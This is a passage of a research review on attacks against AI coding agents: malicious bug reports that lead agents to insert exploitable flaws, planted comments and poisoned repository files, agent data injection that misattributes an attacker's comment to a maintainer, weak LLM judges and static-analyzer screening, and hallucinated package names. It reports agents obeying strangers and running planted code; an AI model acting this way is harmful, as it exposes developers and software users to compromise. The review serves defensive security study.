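The comparison with the other methods is also less clear than the figures of 91% and 20% suggest. Those methods included the attack by Peng and colleagues, which makes a single attempt and which they tested on other types of flaw, and an adapted version of the attack by Przymus and colleagues. The agents often responded to these methods by writing a vulnerable function that nothing called, which Chen and colleagues reasonably counted as harmless. SWExploit, however, could revise its reports until the flaw was connected to the rest of the program. Without these revisions, its success rate among correct patches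 fell from 80% to 63% in the one combination where the researchers tested this.

### One attempt and four types of flaw

Peng and colleagues tested three agents with four models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They first gave the agents honest bug reports and screened the patches that passed all the tests. Depending on the model, 4.3% to 6.0% of these patches contained a security weakness. This baseline is far lower than the one on LSCBench, so an attack's effect is easier to see.

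With malicious reports, the average attack success rate was 14.7% for SWE-agent, 10.4% for mini-SWE-agent and 9.7% for OpenHands. These averages conceal a large difference between types of flaw. Attacks that aimed to expose confidential information did much better than those that aimed for SQL injection, cross-site scripting or code injection. For information exposure, GPT-5 mini in OpenHands had an attack success rate of 40.7%. Kimi-K2 went from 0.8% without an attack to 54.2% with one, and Qwen3-Coder from 9.5% to 19.0%. (The project's web page gives the highest rate in the study as 55.6% in one place and 62.9% in another.)

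Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent has to do. Agents often add logging without being asked, so a request that leads them to log confidential data looks harmless. But they have learned in training to avoid constructions that run text as code.

They also found higher average attack success rates for more capable models, and suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to mislead. But an attack only counts as successful if the patch also fixes the bug, so a model that fixes more bugs gives the attacker more chances. The share of working patches that contain the flaw would be a better test of this idea.

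In another experiment, the researchers forced Kimi-K2's intermediate steps to match those from a run without an attack. The attack still succeeded in 47.5% of attempts, which they attribute to "contamination" of the model's internal state. Put simply, the report stays in the prompt until the end, so the model can still act on it when it writes the patch. A monitor that only tracked which files the agent opened would probably miss the attack.

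### SWEADV

Trad and colleagues took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and made five malicious reports for each. The 750 reports cover five types of flaw: command execution, unsafe loading of stored objects, path traversal, denial of service and weak hashing. The researchers ran mini-SWE-agent on every report with each of three models.

They checked each patch for the intended flaw and for a connection between the flaw and the repaired code. They also ran patches in a container to confirm that the flaw could be triggered. The table's last column, calculated from the two columns before it, shows the share of test-passing patches that contained the flaw.

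| Model | Flaw inserted | Tests passed | Both (attack success) | Flawed share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 81.7% | 63.5% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.2% | 72.9% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 76.3% | 64.1% | 48.5% | 76% |

If a project had merged every patch that passed its tests, roughly three quarters or more of the patches merged in response to these reports would have contained the flaw.

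Among patches that failed the tests, 77% to 80% contained the flaw, about the same as among those that passed, so the tests did almost nothing to filter out the flaws. The malicious reports did not greatly reduce the agents' ability to fix bugs. With the original, honest reports, GPT-5-Mini passed the tests on 55.3% of tasks, MiniMax on 76.0% and DeepSeek on 67.3%. GPT-5-Mini did better with the malicious reports, possibly because they contained more guidance on how to write the code.

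Success rates by flaw type ranged from 40.0% (path traversal with DeepSeek) to 64.0% (weak hashing with MiniMax). Trad and colleagues suggest that weak hashing takes only a small local change, whereas code that writes files is more likely to conflict with the project's tests.

### Catching the report or the patch

A project could stop such an attack by screening reports before the agent starts work or by inspecting the patch afterwards. Trad and colleagues tried both, using four language models as judges. They also ran two static analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, on the patches.

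| Detector | Average accuracy | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|
| Judges reading the report | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Static analyzers on the patch | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| Judges reading the patch and the analyzers' warnings | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| Judges reading the report, the patch and the warnings | 65.9% | 75.8% |

The judges that read only the report had a list of warning signs to look for. Without it, their average accuracy was 44.5%.

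Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector gets right. Most of the cases here were vulnerable, so an analyzer could score only 39.4% by missing many vulnerabilities, even if it never flagged a sound patch. For GPT-5-Mini, the published scores fit a test set of 394 vulnerable patches and 83 sound ones written in response to the honest reports. The scores imply that Bandit flagged 43 of the vulnerable patches and none of the sound ones, so it was right about 43 + 83 = 126 of 477 patches, or 26%. A coin toss would have been right about half the time, and rejecting every patch would have scored 83%, but neither would help a maintainer tell vulnerable patches from sound ones.

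The same rule would have averaged about 80% across the three models, while the best detector in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to everything, scored 75.8%. The detector was still far more useful. Judging by its scores, it caught about 70% of the flawed patches and wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound ones. These two rates, recall and the false alarm rate, are more informative than accuracy here because they don't depend on how many attacks the researchers put into the test set.

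In a real project, honest reports would far outnumber malicious ones. If 10 of 10,000 reports were malicious, a detector with these error rates would catch seven and raise about 300 false alarms. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much effort it takes to check an alarm. The false alarm rate might also be higher on the vague and incomplete reports that real projects receive.

Przymus and colleagues tested filters on 51 malicious bug reports and 100 real ones from the Requests project, a Python library. The best filter, OpenAI's o4-mini with a custom prompt, caught 47% of the malicious reports and wrongly flagged 3 of the real ones. GPT-4.1-mini caught only 24% and wrongly flagged 34. Two versions of LlamaGuard, an off-the-shelf filter that Meta built to recognise harmful requests, caught none. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a filter for harmful content could not tell their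 malicious reports from ordinary ones, and that having a model rephrase each report barely reduced the attack's success.

Reviewing the patches afterwards gave somewhat better results in the study by Przymus and colleagues, but they would have been hard to use in practice. CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. GitHub Copilot's automatic review made a security-related remark on 30, but only one of these remarks was among the prominent, high-confidence comments. A maintainer would have had to read the rest, including some that Copilot hides by default, and work out which mattered.

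### Why the judges missed attacks

Trad and colleagues sampled 600 cases in which the judges with the most information had missed a flawed patch. They had GPT-5.4 sort the judges' explanations into categories, then checked a sample by hand and agreed with 95.4% of its categorizations.

In 359 cases (60%), the judge accepted the harmful code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161 (27%), it looked for an explicit sign of malicious intent and found none. In 19 cases, it identified the code as dangerous but attributed the danger to poor engineering. The remaining 61 included cases where the judge accepted a security or testing rationale, or found the evidence too weak.

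Some of these misses may have occurred because the researchers asked the judges whether a change was adversarial. A judge could notice dangerous code but dismiss it as "poor engineering", even though a maintainer has good reason to reject an exploitable patch whatever the motive behind it. Asking whether an attacker could exploit the patch might therefore catch more flaws, but also lead to more objections to honest but careless code.

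Evidence from a different attack supports this. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) had language models review code changes that exploit tests had confirmed were vulnerable. Reviewers with neutral instructions approved 24.8% of them on average. When told to review the code as a penetration tester would, five reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. One of these five, a small open model, also rejected 4.6% of 608 real pull requests. The researchers had chosen the attacks partly because they got past neutral reviewers, so some of the improvement may not carry over to attackers who expect a suspicious reviewer.

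Human reviewers might also do better than these figures suggest. A developer and a security specialist read the reports by Przymus and colleagues and found them plausible at first glance, but thought a person could have stopped most of them after a closer look. Requests to undo security fixes were among the harder ones to recognise as malicious. This estimate is optimistic because neither reader was working through a backlog of reports, unaware that some were malicious.

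### Reports that had already worked

For SWEADV, Trad and colleagues kept a report only if it had already led an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert the flaw, and that agent used the same framework as the ones they later tested. The 48.5% to 54.0% success rates therefore apply to reports that had worked at least once on another model, and are not estimates of how often a typical malicious report would succeed on the first attempt. They are still relevant to a determined attacker, who can also discard reports that fail.

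Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and reported an attack success rate of 85.4%, the study's most alarming number. The selection was much stronger for this test because, to save money, they used only the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models. They conclude that better coding models "might actually be easier to fool" because they follow instructions more closely.

The 206 cases cannot support that conclusion. They were chosen because the other three models had inserted the flaw in every one, and Opus inserted it in 86.4%. If anything, Opus looks slightly more resistant, although some decline is expected when cases are chosen for their extreme results. Opus produced a working but flawed patch for about 176 reports, so the attack would have succeeded on at least 23% of all 750 even if Opus had resisted every report outside the sample.

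SWExploit also succeeded less often when Trad and colleagues reran it as a baseline. On 100 tasks, its attack success rate was 18.8% for GPT-5-Mini, 23.2% for MiniMax and 26.4% for DeepSeek. Since the agents fixed about 95% of these bugs, 20% to 28% of the correct patches contained the flaw, compared with 71% to 91% in the original study.

The drop has several possible causes. The original attack adapted its reports to each agent, while the rerun used fixed ones. The rerun also tested newer models, and the researchers had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five flaw types because those reports hadn't been published. Unfamiliarity with the attack probably doesn't explain the drop, because two of the researchers had helped create it. In the original study, reports written for one model often worked on others, but the rerun suggests that this has limits. It also shows that an attack's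 success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which models were tested and how many times the reports were revised.

### Who could use the flaw

A flaw in the code is only useful to an attacker who can supply the input that activates it. In SWEADV, that input comes from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. The person or system that starts the program normally controls them, rather than a visitor to a website. The container tests supplied the variables directly, so they confirm that the flaw works when given the input, but not that an outsider could supply it.

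Many ordinary tools run a command named in an environment variable, for instance to open the user's preferred text editor. Someone who can change these variables on a server can often run commands there already. A patch that adds this behavior could still be dangerous, for example when a less trusted user can set variables for a program with more privileges. But many of the patches that SWEADV counts as vulnerable would be useless to a remote attacker who had no other access to the system.

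SWExploit has a milder version of this problem. Text that reaches a particular function triggers its flaws, which is closer to what an outsider can supply, but whether an outsider's text reaches that function depends on the application. SWE-bench includes Django, which handles requests from strangers in many web applications, but also Astropy, a library that astronomers mostly run on their own data. Chen and colleagues' exploit tests show that the patched code misbehaves on the chosen input, but not that a user of a deployed program could supply that input.

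A stricter study would attack a running application from the outside, as BaxBench and LSCBench do. It would probably find lower rates, but those rates would be a better measure of the risk to the software's users.

### Obedience or failure

It is also unclear whether the agent did anything wrong. In SWEADV, the malicious report adds a requirement, and the agent implements it. An agent that refused every unusual request would be of little use, and the same request might be legitimate if it came from the project's owner.

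This objection is strongest for features that are safe in some settings, and weaker for code that no careful developer would add without asking why, such as a way to run arbitrary commands in an unrelated function. The agent also works for the maintainers, who have not approved the stranger's requirement. A human contractor in the same position could fix the bug and let the owner decide on the rest.

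Sending the agent the same request from a stranger and from a maintainer would help show whether it considers who is asking. If it complied equally often with both, it would be ignoring who had asked, whereas complying only with the maintainer would mean it treated the stranger's report as information rather than as an order. A third group, made up of honest reports that ask for harmless features, would show whether a more cautious agent had simply become less helpful.

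A general reminder to be careful does not solve the problem. When Peng and colleagues added an instruction to avoid risky patterns and keep things "secure and private", the success rate for information exposure fell from 54.2% to 43.3% for Kimi-K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% for Qwen3-Coder. Both rates were still well above those without an attack.

### Newer models

None of the experiments with SWExploit, SWEADV or the attack by Peng and colleagues included the newest models. The most recent Claude model in these experiments was Opus 4.5, which received only the 206 preselected reports. Results for later models come from attacks that differ from these in important ways.

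Steinberg and Gal tested nine agents, with models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against an attacker who can write the project's internal work tickets. Exploit tests confirmed the intended flaw in 53% to 86% of cases, with Opus 4.6 lowest. These rates don't apply to public bug reports, because the attacker has more authority than a stranger filing one and the researchers had preselected the cases. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem disappeared with the models of early 2026.

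The newest evidence is more encouraging, but it only measures whether models obey hidden commands. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 hidden instructions found on GitHub to five models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families. Four never carried out an instruction, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna carried out eight. Each model had only one try per instruction, and Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs. A model could pass this test and still write a vulnerable patch for a bug report that contains no hidden command but asks for the wrong thing.

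## Attacks through repository files and pages the agent reads

Besides bug reports, an attacker can plant text in the code comments, documentation, rule files, issue threads and web pages that a coding agent may read during a task. Many of these are written by people the developer doesn't know. Researchers have tested whether planted text can make an agent write vulnerable code or run an attacker's command on the developer's machine. The evidence on commands is stronger because those tests used full agents, whereas most tests of whether planted text leads to vulnerable code used a model on its own.

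### Why agents confuse text with instructions

A programmer can send a database the query and the user's input separately, which lets the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary because it receives the developer's request and outside text in one prompt. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) note in *Hidden in the Comments* that the prompt does not reliably show who wrote which part.

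Some defences try to add the missing boundary between instructions and data. AI companies can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text from other sources, and a harness can mark untrusted passages as data. But the model still has to apply the distinction itself, which training makes more likely but does not guarantee.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. Documentation lists the commands that install the project, a comment may describe what an unfinished function should do, and an issue thread may contain the right fix. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the developer's request, but a malicious one can look like an ordinary installation step.

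Rule files and skill files are harder still to defend. A rule file contains a project's guidance for agents, and a skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task. Harnesses load both so that the model will follow them, so an attacker who can edit one does not have to trick the model into treating data as instructions. The poisoned rule files that Liu and colleagues tested often got assistants to run harmful commands, but the hostile memory files in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues did not consistently make generated code less secure.

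### Comments that ask for insecure code

Munir and colleagues tested planted comments on ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 small Python programs that handle web requests. In every program, a comment described insecure behavior for the missing code to implement. The tasks covered ten types of weakness, including SQL injection, path traversal and unsafe loading of stored objects. For comparison, each model also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks.

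A program counted as vulnerable if a static analyzer, another automated detector or a small language model reported a weakness of at least medium severity. By this measure, 77.4% to 92.3% of the programs with insecure comments were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary ones.

This difference overstates the effect of the comments, because the tasks also differed. Every program in the attack set passed a user's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. The models might have written many vulnerable programs for the same web tasks even with harmless comments, as agents do on LSCBench without any attacker. A cleaner experiment would change only the comment, as Sun and colleagues changed only the related code.

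The prompt also told the models to complete every part of the program marked by such a comment, so they were doing the assigned task when they followed it, not mistaking a stranger's text for an instruction. The experiment shows that these models readily write insecure code when asked, but not how often a planted comment would override or add to a developer's own request. Munir and colleagues say that they measured compliance rather than the success of a complete attack.

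The results also carry some uncertainty because they depend on the choice of detector. The detectors counted any weakness, including ones the comment had not asked for. Without the pattern-based detector, whose rules might overlap with the requested flaws, the vulnerable share fell but remained high, at 62–79% for eight of the models and 46–54% for the other two.

Comparisons between the models are more reliable because they all received the same tasks. The study included three pairs of models that shared their initial training, with only one model in each pair then tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model produced vulnerable code less often in every pair, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points, even though this tuning might be expected to make a model more likely to obey planted comments. Size made no clear difference, but the models had only 3 to 13 billion parameters, so this result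 may not hold for today's much larger models.

When used to screen the finished code, Bandit flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable programs and the language-model judge flagged 71.0%. Together with a data-flow analyzer, they flagged 78.4%. Munir and colleagues had also used these tools to help decide which programs counted as vulnerable, which slightly inflates the rates. When they left the tools out of that decision, the combined rate fell to 74.5%.

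Two studies used less direct manipulation. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered web examples that an assistant might consult for a programming problem. The attack succeeded in 84.29% of tests on four models and in 75.92% on a real application. *XOXO* (Štorek and colleagues, 2025) altered the code in a model's context without changing what it did. It reports an average success rate of 75.72% over five tasks and eleven models, but this counts incorrect outputs of any kind, not just vulnerable code.

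Both studies used an automated search to find alterations that worked, which takes more effort than writing a single comment. Both mainly tested models on individual requests rather than agents working through a repository. An agent might never open the poisoned file, or might notice the problem while testing, but it might also read more untrusted text than a model given one prepared prompt.

### Ordinary tasks in a poisoned repository

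*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested full agents with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). The attacker can change any file in a repository, for example after taking over a contributor's account, and waits for a developer to download the repository and run an agent on it. The attacker wants to send a file from the developer's machine to the attacker's server.

Zhu and colleagues planted code that runs whenever the project executes the file containing it, so the attack needs no text disguised as an instruction. They put the code in a build configuration file for the project setup task and in a test file for the other tasks. A developer doing the same work by hand could also trigger the attack, so it is not prompt injection in the usual sense. An agent can prevent it only by noticing the code before running it.

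The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, which could run any command without asking for approval. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 20 real projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. For each project, they combined four tasks with four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of guidance files and two versions of the planted code, one less visible than the other, for a total of 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if a dummy server received the target file. A language model judged whether the agent had warned about the planted code, and its labels differed from human labels in 6 of 192 runs.

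| Task | Attack success rate | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The rates were low for fixing bugs and adding features because these tasks involve more selective work, which made the agent less likely to execute the poisoned file. An agent told to run the whole test suite will probably execute it. The low rates are not evidence that the agent was more careful, since it hardly ever warned about the planted code in those runs.

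The agent warned much more often when setting up a project than when running its tests, although both tasks involve running the project's code. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agent interprets files differently depending on the task, inspecting configuration files for problems during set-up but treating test files as code it has to get working. In one project, the agent found the suspicious entry during set-up and warned before running anything. When asked to run the tests, it read the planted test file without comment and went on repairing and rerunning the tests.

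The type of file may explain part of this difference, because the planted code was in a configuration file for one task and a test file for the other. Whether the agent opened the file does not explain the difference. Without extra guidance files, the agent read the planted file in 86.4% of set-up runs and 72.3% of test runs. Among the runs in which it read the file, it warned in 35.7% during set-up and 11.3% during testing, and the attack succeeded in 26.4% and 51.3%, respectively.

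The published figures also imply that, when the agent had not read the file, the attack succeeded in 11 of 22 set-up runs and 12 of 44 test runs. Reading the file was therefore associated with a lower attack success rate during set-up but a higher one during testing. One possible reason is that agents often open a test file because it has just failed, and by then the planted code may already have run.

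### Short requests and other agents

Zhu and colleagues took the alternative phrasings of requests from screenshots of real prompts on social media. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with the standard wording, compared with 20.5% for very short, indirect requests, 21.1% for chatty requests and 26.5% for requests full of typing errors. Only the reduction for short requests was statistically significant (p = 0.036), which is weak evidence given the three comparisons.

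The paper offers two conflicting explanations for this reduction. Either a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the planted code, or the agent does less work and never reaches it. The second fits the data better, because the agent read the planted file about as often as with the standard wording and did not warn more often. In one project, the standard request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, while the short one led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, which stopped before the poisoned tests. Shorter requests are therefore a poor defence, because any protection comes from the agent doing less of the work.

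Incomplete work also makes it hard to compare agents. Without extra guidance files, the attack succeeded in 23.0% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.5, 22.6% for Codex with GPT-5.4, 7.7% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 therefore seemed far safer in OpenCode than in Codex. But according to the paper's list of runs, OpenCode completed only 20.6% of its tasks, compared with 36.8% for Codex with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code completed none of 610. The zero suggests a fault in the test set-up or the scoring. The other task-success figures are also unreliable, as another table gives 64.3% instead of 36.8% for the Codex runs with GPT-5.4. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the low attack rates are not good evidence that OpenCode or Claude Code offers better protection.

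### Warnings that did not stop the attack

CIPR also tested whether written security rules help. The agent worked with no extra guidance files, with skill files meant to make it more productive, or with both skill files and security rules. The rules, for example, banned the agent from running unverified code and required it to ask before making network requests.

| Guidance files | Attack success rate | Runs with a warning |
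|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Skill files | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Skill files and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the security rules. Warnings rose by 4.7 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Successful attacks fell by 3.2 points, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues report that the agent often issued its warning while the planted code was running or after it had finished. The agent can therefore describe the attack accurately after the file has left the machine. When an agent works unattended, a warning also does not stop the attack, because it is only a message in the conversation.

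The rules were probably also hard to apply. A ban on running unverified code conflicts with an instruction to run a project's tests. A rule about asking before network requests works only if the agent knows a request is coming, and here the request came from code inside a test or configuration file.

The results for individual tasks, averaged over the four ways of phrasing the request, fit this account:

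| Task | No guidance files | Skill files | Skill files and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Set up the project | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 9.6% | 11.9% |

The attack success rate fell most during set-up, when the agent was already more likely to examine the planted file critically. For bug fixes, the rate was higher with the rules than without guidance files, though most of the increase also appeared with skill files alone. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

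Zhu and colleagues recommend software that halts the agent when it raises an alert, and stricter checks of configuration and test files before they run. Blocking outgoing connections would have prevented this theft whether or not the agent noticed anything. But many projects need to download packages during set-up, so a developer would have to allow some connections or prepare the packages in advance.

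### Misleading an agent about who wrote a comment

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that telling an agent to follow only the advice of a project's maintainers can fail as a precaution. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, when a developer asks for the maintainer's fix from an issue thread. The attacker has only an ordinary account and can post a comment.

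The agent receives commenters' names and comments together, and the model has to work out who wrote what. Choi and colleagues got all three agents to attribute an attacker's suggestion to a maintainer and run the attacker's command. GitHub's record of who wrote the comment was correct throughout, but the model misread it. In a related attack, the agents mistook a false description of a pull request's changes for the changes themselves, so they merged the pull request without examining what it actually changed.

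By default, all three agents ask for approval before running a command. This did not prevent the attack, because the on-screen explanation repeated the agent's mistake. A developer who relied on it would think they were approving a maintainer's fix. They could discover the deception by checking the thread on GitHub, but would then be repeating part of the work they had given to the agent.

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The model treats the attacker's text as trustworthy information, rather than as an instruction as in ordinary prompt injection, and carries on with the developer's task. A defence that looks for hidden commands or a change of task may therefore not detect the attack. In tests against advanced agent defences, agent data injection succeeded in up to 50.0% of attempts, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions.

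The demonstrations on the three coding agents show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it works. In separate tests on six models, it succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts with JSON. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. Choi and colleagues say that sandboxing and tracking where data came from can prevent such attacks, but only with detailed policies. For the issue thread, a harness could select the maintainers' comments by account before the model reads them, so the model would not have to judge who wrote what.

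### Injection rates published by AI developers

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include prompt-injection success rates for coding far below most academic figures. The table compares them with results for other kinds of work.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
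| Coding, adaptive attacker | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Gray Swan's general benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's general benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's general benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |

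The figures for Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. With safeguards, the rate for the graphical interface after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took the other two coding rates from the June card for Fable 5. An adaptive attacker changes its approach after failures, so it is stronger than one that keeps using the same text.

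Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher attack success rate in coding. Unless the newer model is easier to attack, the later test was probably harder. A rate of 0% therefore means that a particular attacker failed, and a better one might succeed.

The 0.41% for Fable 5 could be the share of single attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts. The second would be much more reassuring. If each attempt independently had a 0.41% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰).

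In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate against an older model rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates after ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others. The overall rate still rises steeply with the number of attempts, so a single-attempt rate is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker.

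The figures from Gray Swan, a security company, come from a benchmark that is not specific to coding but allows comparisons between developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, eight times that of Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios.

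Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the June coding rates no longer describe its latest model.

### Why the academic rates are higher

Weak attackers do not explain the low rates in the system cards. Anthropic's June test allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, while CIPR used fixed code and gave the attacker one chance per run. Other things being equal, this should have made Anthropic's rates higher than CIPR's.

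Differences between models explain part of the gap. CIPR's main experiment used GPT-5.4, and Munir and colleagues used small open-weight models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which tested both companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be compromised within 15 attempts. A newer Claude model might therefore have done better in the academic tests.

The type of attack probably matters more. The tests in the system cards measure whether a model follows instructions planted in material it reads. In CIPR, the attacker only needs the agent to run a project's code, which the developer has often told it to do. A model that never follows hidden instructions could still run a poisoned test suite, or apply a stranger's fix after misidentifying who wrote it.

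Developers may also have trained their models on attacks similar to those in their own tests, which would make the models look safer against unfamiliar attacks than they are. An external benchmark reduces this problem, though developers can still prepare for a benchmark they know.

Even a very low success rate can matter when many agents read the same file. If an attacker wrote one piece of text and planted it in a popular project, and it worked as often as an average single attempt against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, 10,000 encounters would produce about 20 successful attacks.

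## Attacks through dependencies and setup instructions

A coding agent also helps decide which outside code a project runs. A dependency is a package of code that the project uses but its developers did not write, such as a library for reading spreadsheets. The project lists its dependencies, often with version numbers, in a file called a manifest. A program called a package manager then downloads them from a registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

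A package choice can make a project exploitable in several ways:

- The agent picks a version with a known vulnerability.
- It picks a lookalike, a malicious package whose name resembles that of a real one.
- It invents a name that doesn't exist, and an attacker registers that name.
- It asks for the right name, but the package manager fetches the package from an untrusted registry.

Functional tests miss all four because they only check what the program does. A vulnerable version usually works as well as the fixed one, and a malicious package can include a working copy of the library it imitates. An invented package name makes the installation fail only until someone registers it.

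Most security tests of code also miss bad packages. The exploit tests in LSCBench attack the code the agent wrote, and static analyzers normally scan the project's own files. LSCBench also ran without network access, so its agents could not download a bad package. Detecting one requires information from outside the project, such as a vulnerability database or a list of trusted registries.

### Vulnerable versions without an attacker

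*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose vulnerable versions in ordinary work. The study analysed 117,062 dependency changes in 33,596 agent-written and 6,618 human-written pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. A version counted as vulnerable if it had a vulnerability disclosed before the pull request.

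| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions introduced | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

A safe release already existed for 87% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose. For 37% of them, compared with 13% of those humans chose, moving to a safe release required a major version upgrade, which can break existing code.

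Singla and colleagues did not match human and agent pull requests by task, and they present the human figures only as context. The work probably differed a lot, since human pull requests changed almost ten dependencies on average and agent pull requests fewer than two. A developer who sets out to replace old packages will fix many vulnerabilities, so the gap in net effect may partly reflect how often humans and agents are given that task. The 2.46% also doesn't measure the share of projects that are exploitable, because a project may never call the vulnerable function.

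The proposed benchmark DepDec-Bench would give agents fixed tasks and score their package choices as well as their test results. It would check whether an agent reuses packages the project already has, avoids unnecessary ones and picks safe versions, with and without a written policy.

Agents choose old versions partly because they recall them from training data. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave agents 60 tasks based on popular packages, without mentioning any dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code declared a version older than the latest in 29% of valid runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode did so in 39%.

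Much of this came from GitHub Actions, which are reusable components for building and testing projects. Both agents specified an outdated version in all 30 runs involving them. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. Neither agent specified an old version in the Python and npm tasks, mostly because they used commands that look up the latest release. The study did not measure how many of the old versions were vulnerable.

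### Package names that models invent

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. The study used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

An attacker benefits most when models repeat the same invented package name. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that researchers reran 500 prompts ten times each, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, although that count doesn't show how many of the downloads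 followed a model's advice.

Churilov reports the newest rates, from giving the 2024 study's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one such name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, did about as well as the others.

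These rates depend on how researchers count invented packages. Churilov originally reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and corrected them in November 2026. The largest correction concerned Python packages whose name on PyPI differs from the name used in code. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that mistaking Python's built-in modules for invented packages can inflate the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov's uncorrected range is around the 2024 average for commercial models, so there is little sign that these models have improved.

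*WildCode Revisited* (2025) suggests that newer models mostly invent one-off package names, which would make the attack harder. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names but accounted for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented name. A single malicious package could therefore reach users of several companies' models, though registry rules block some of these names.

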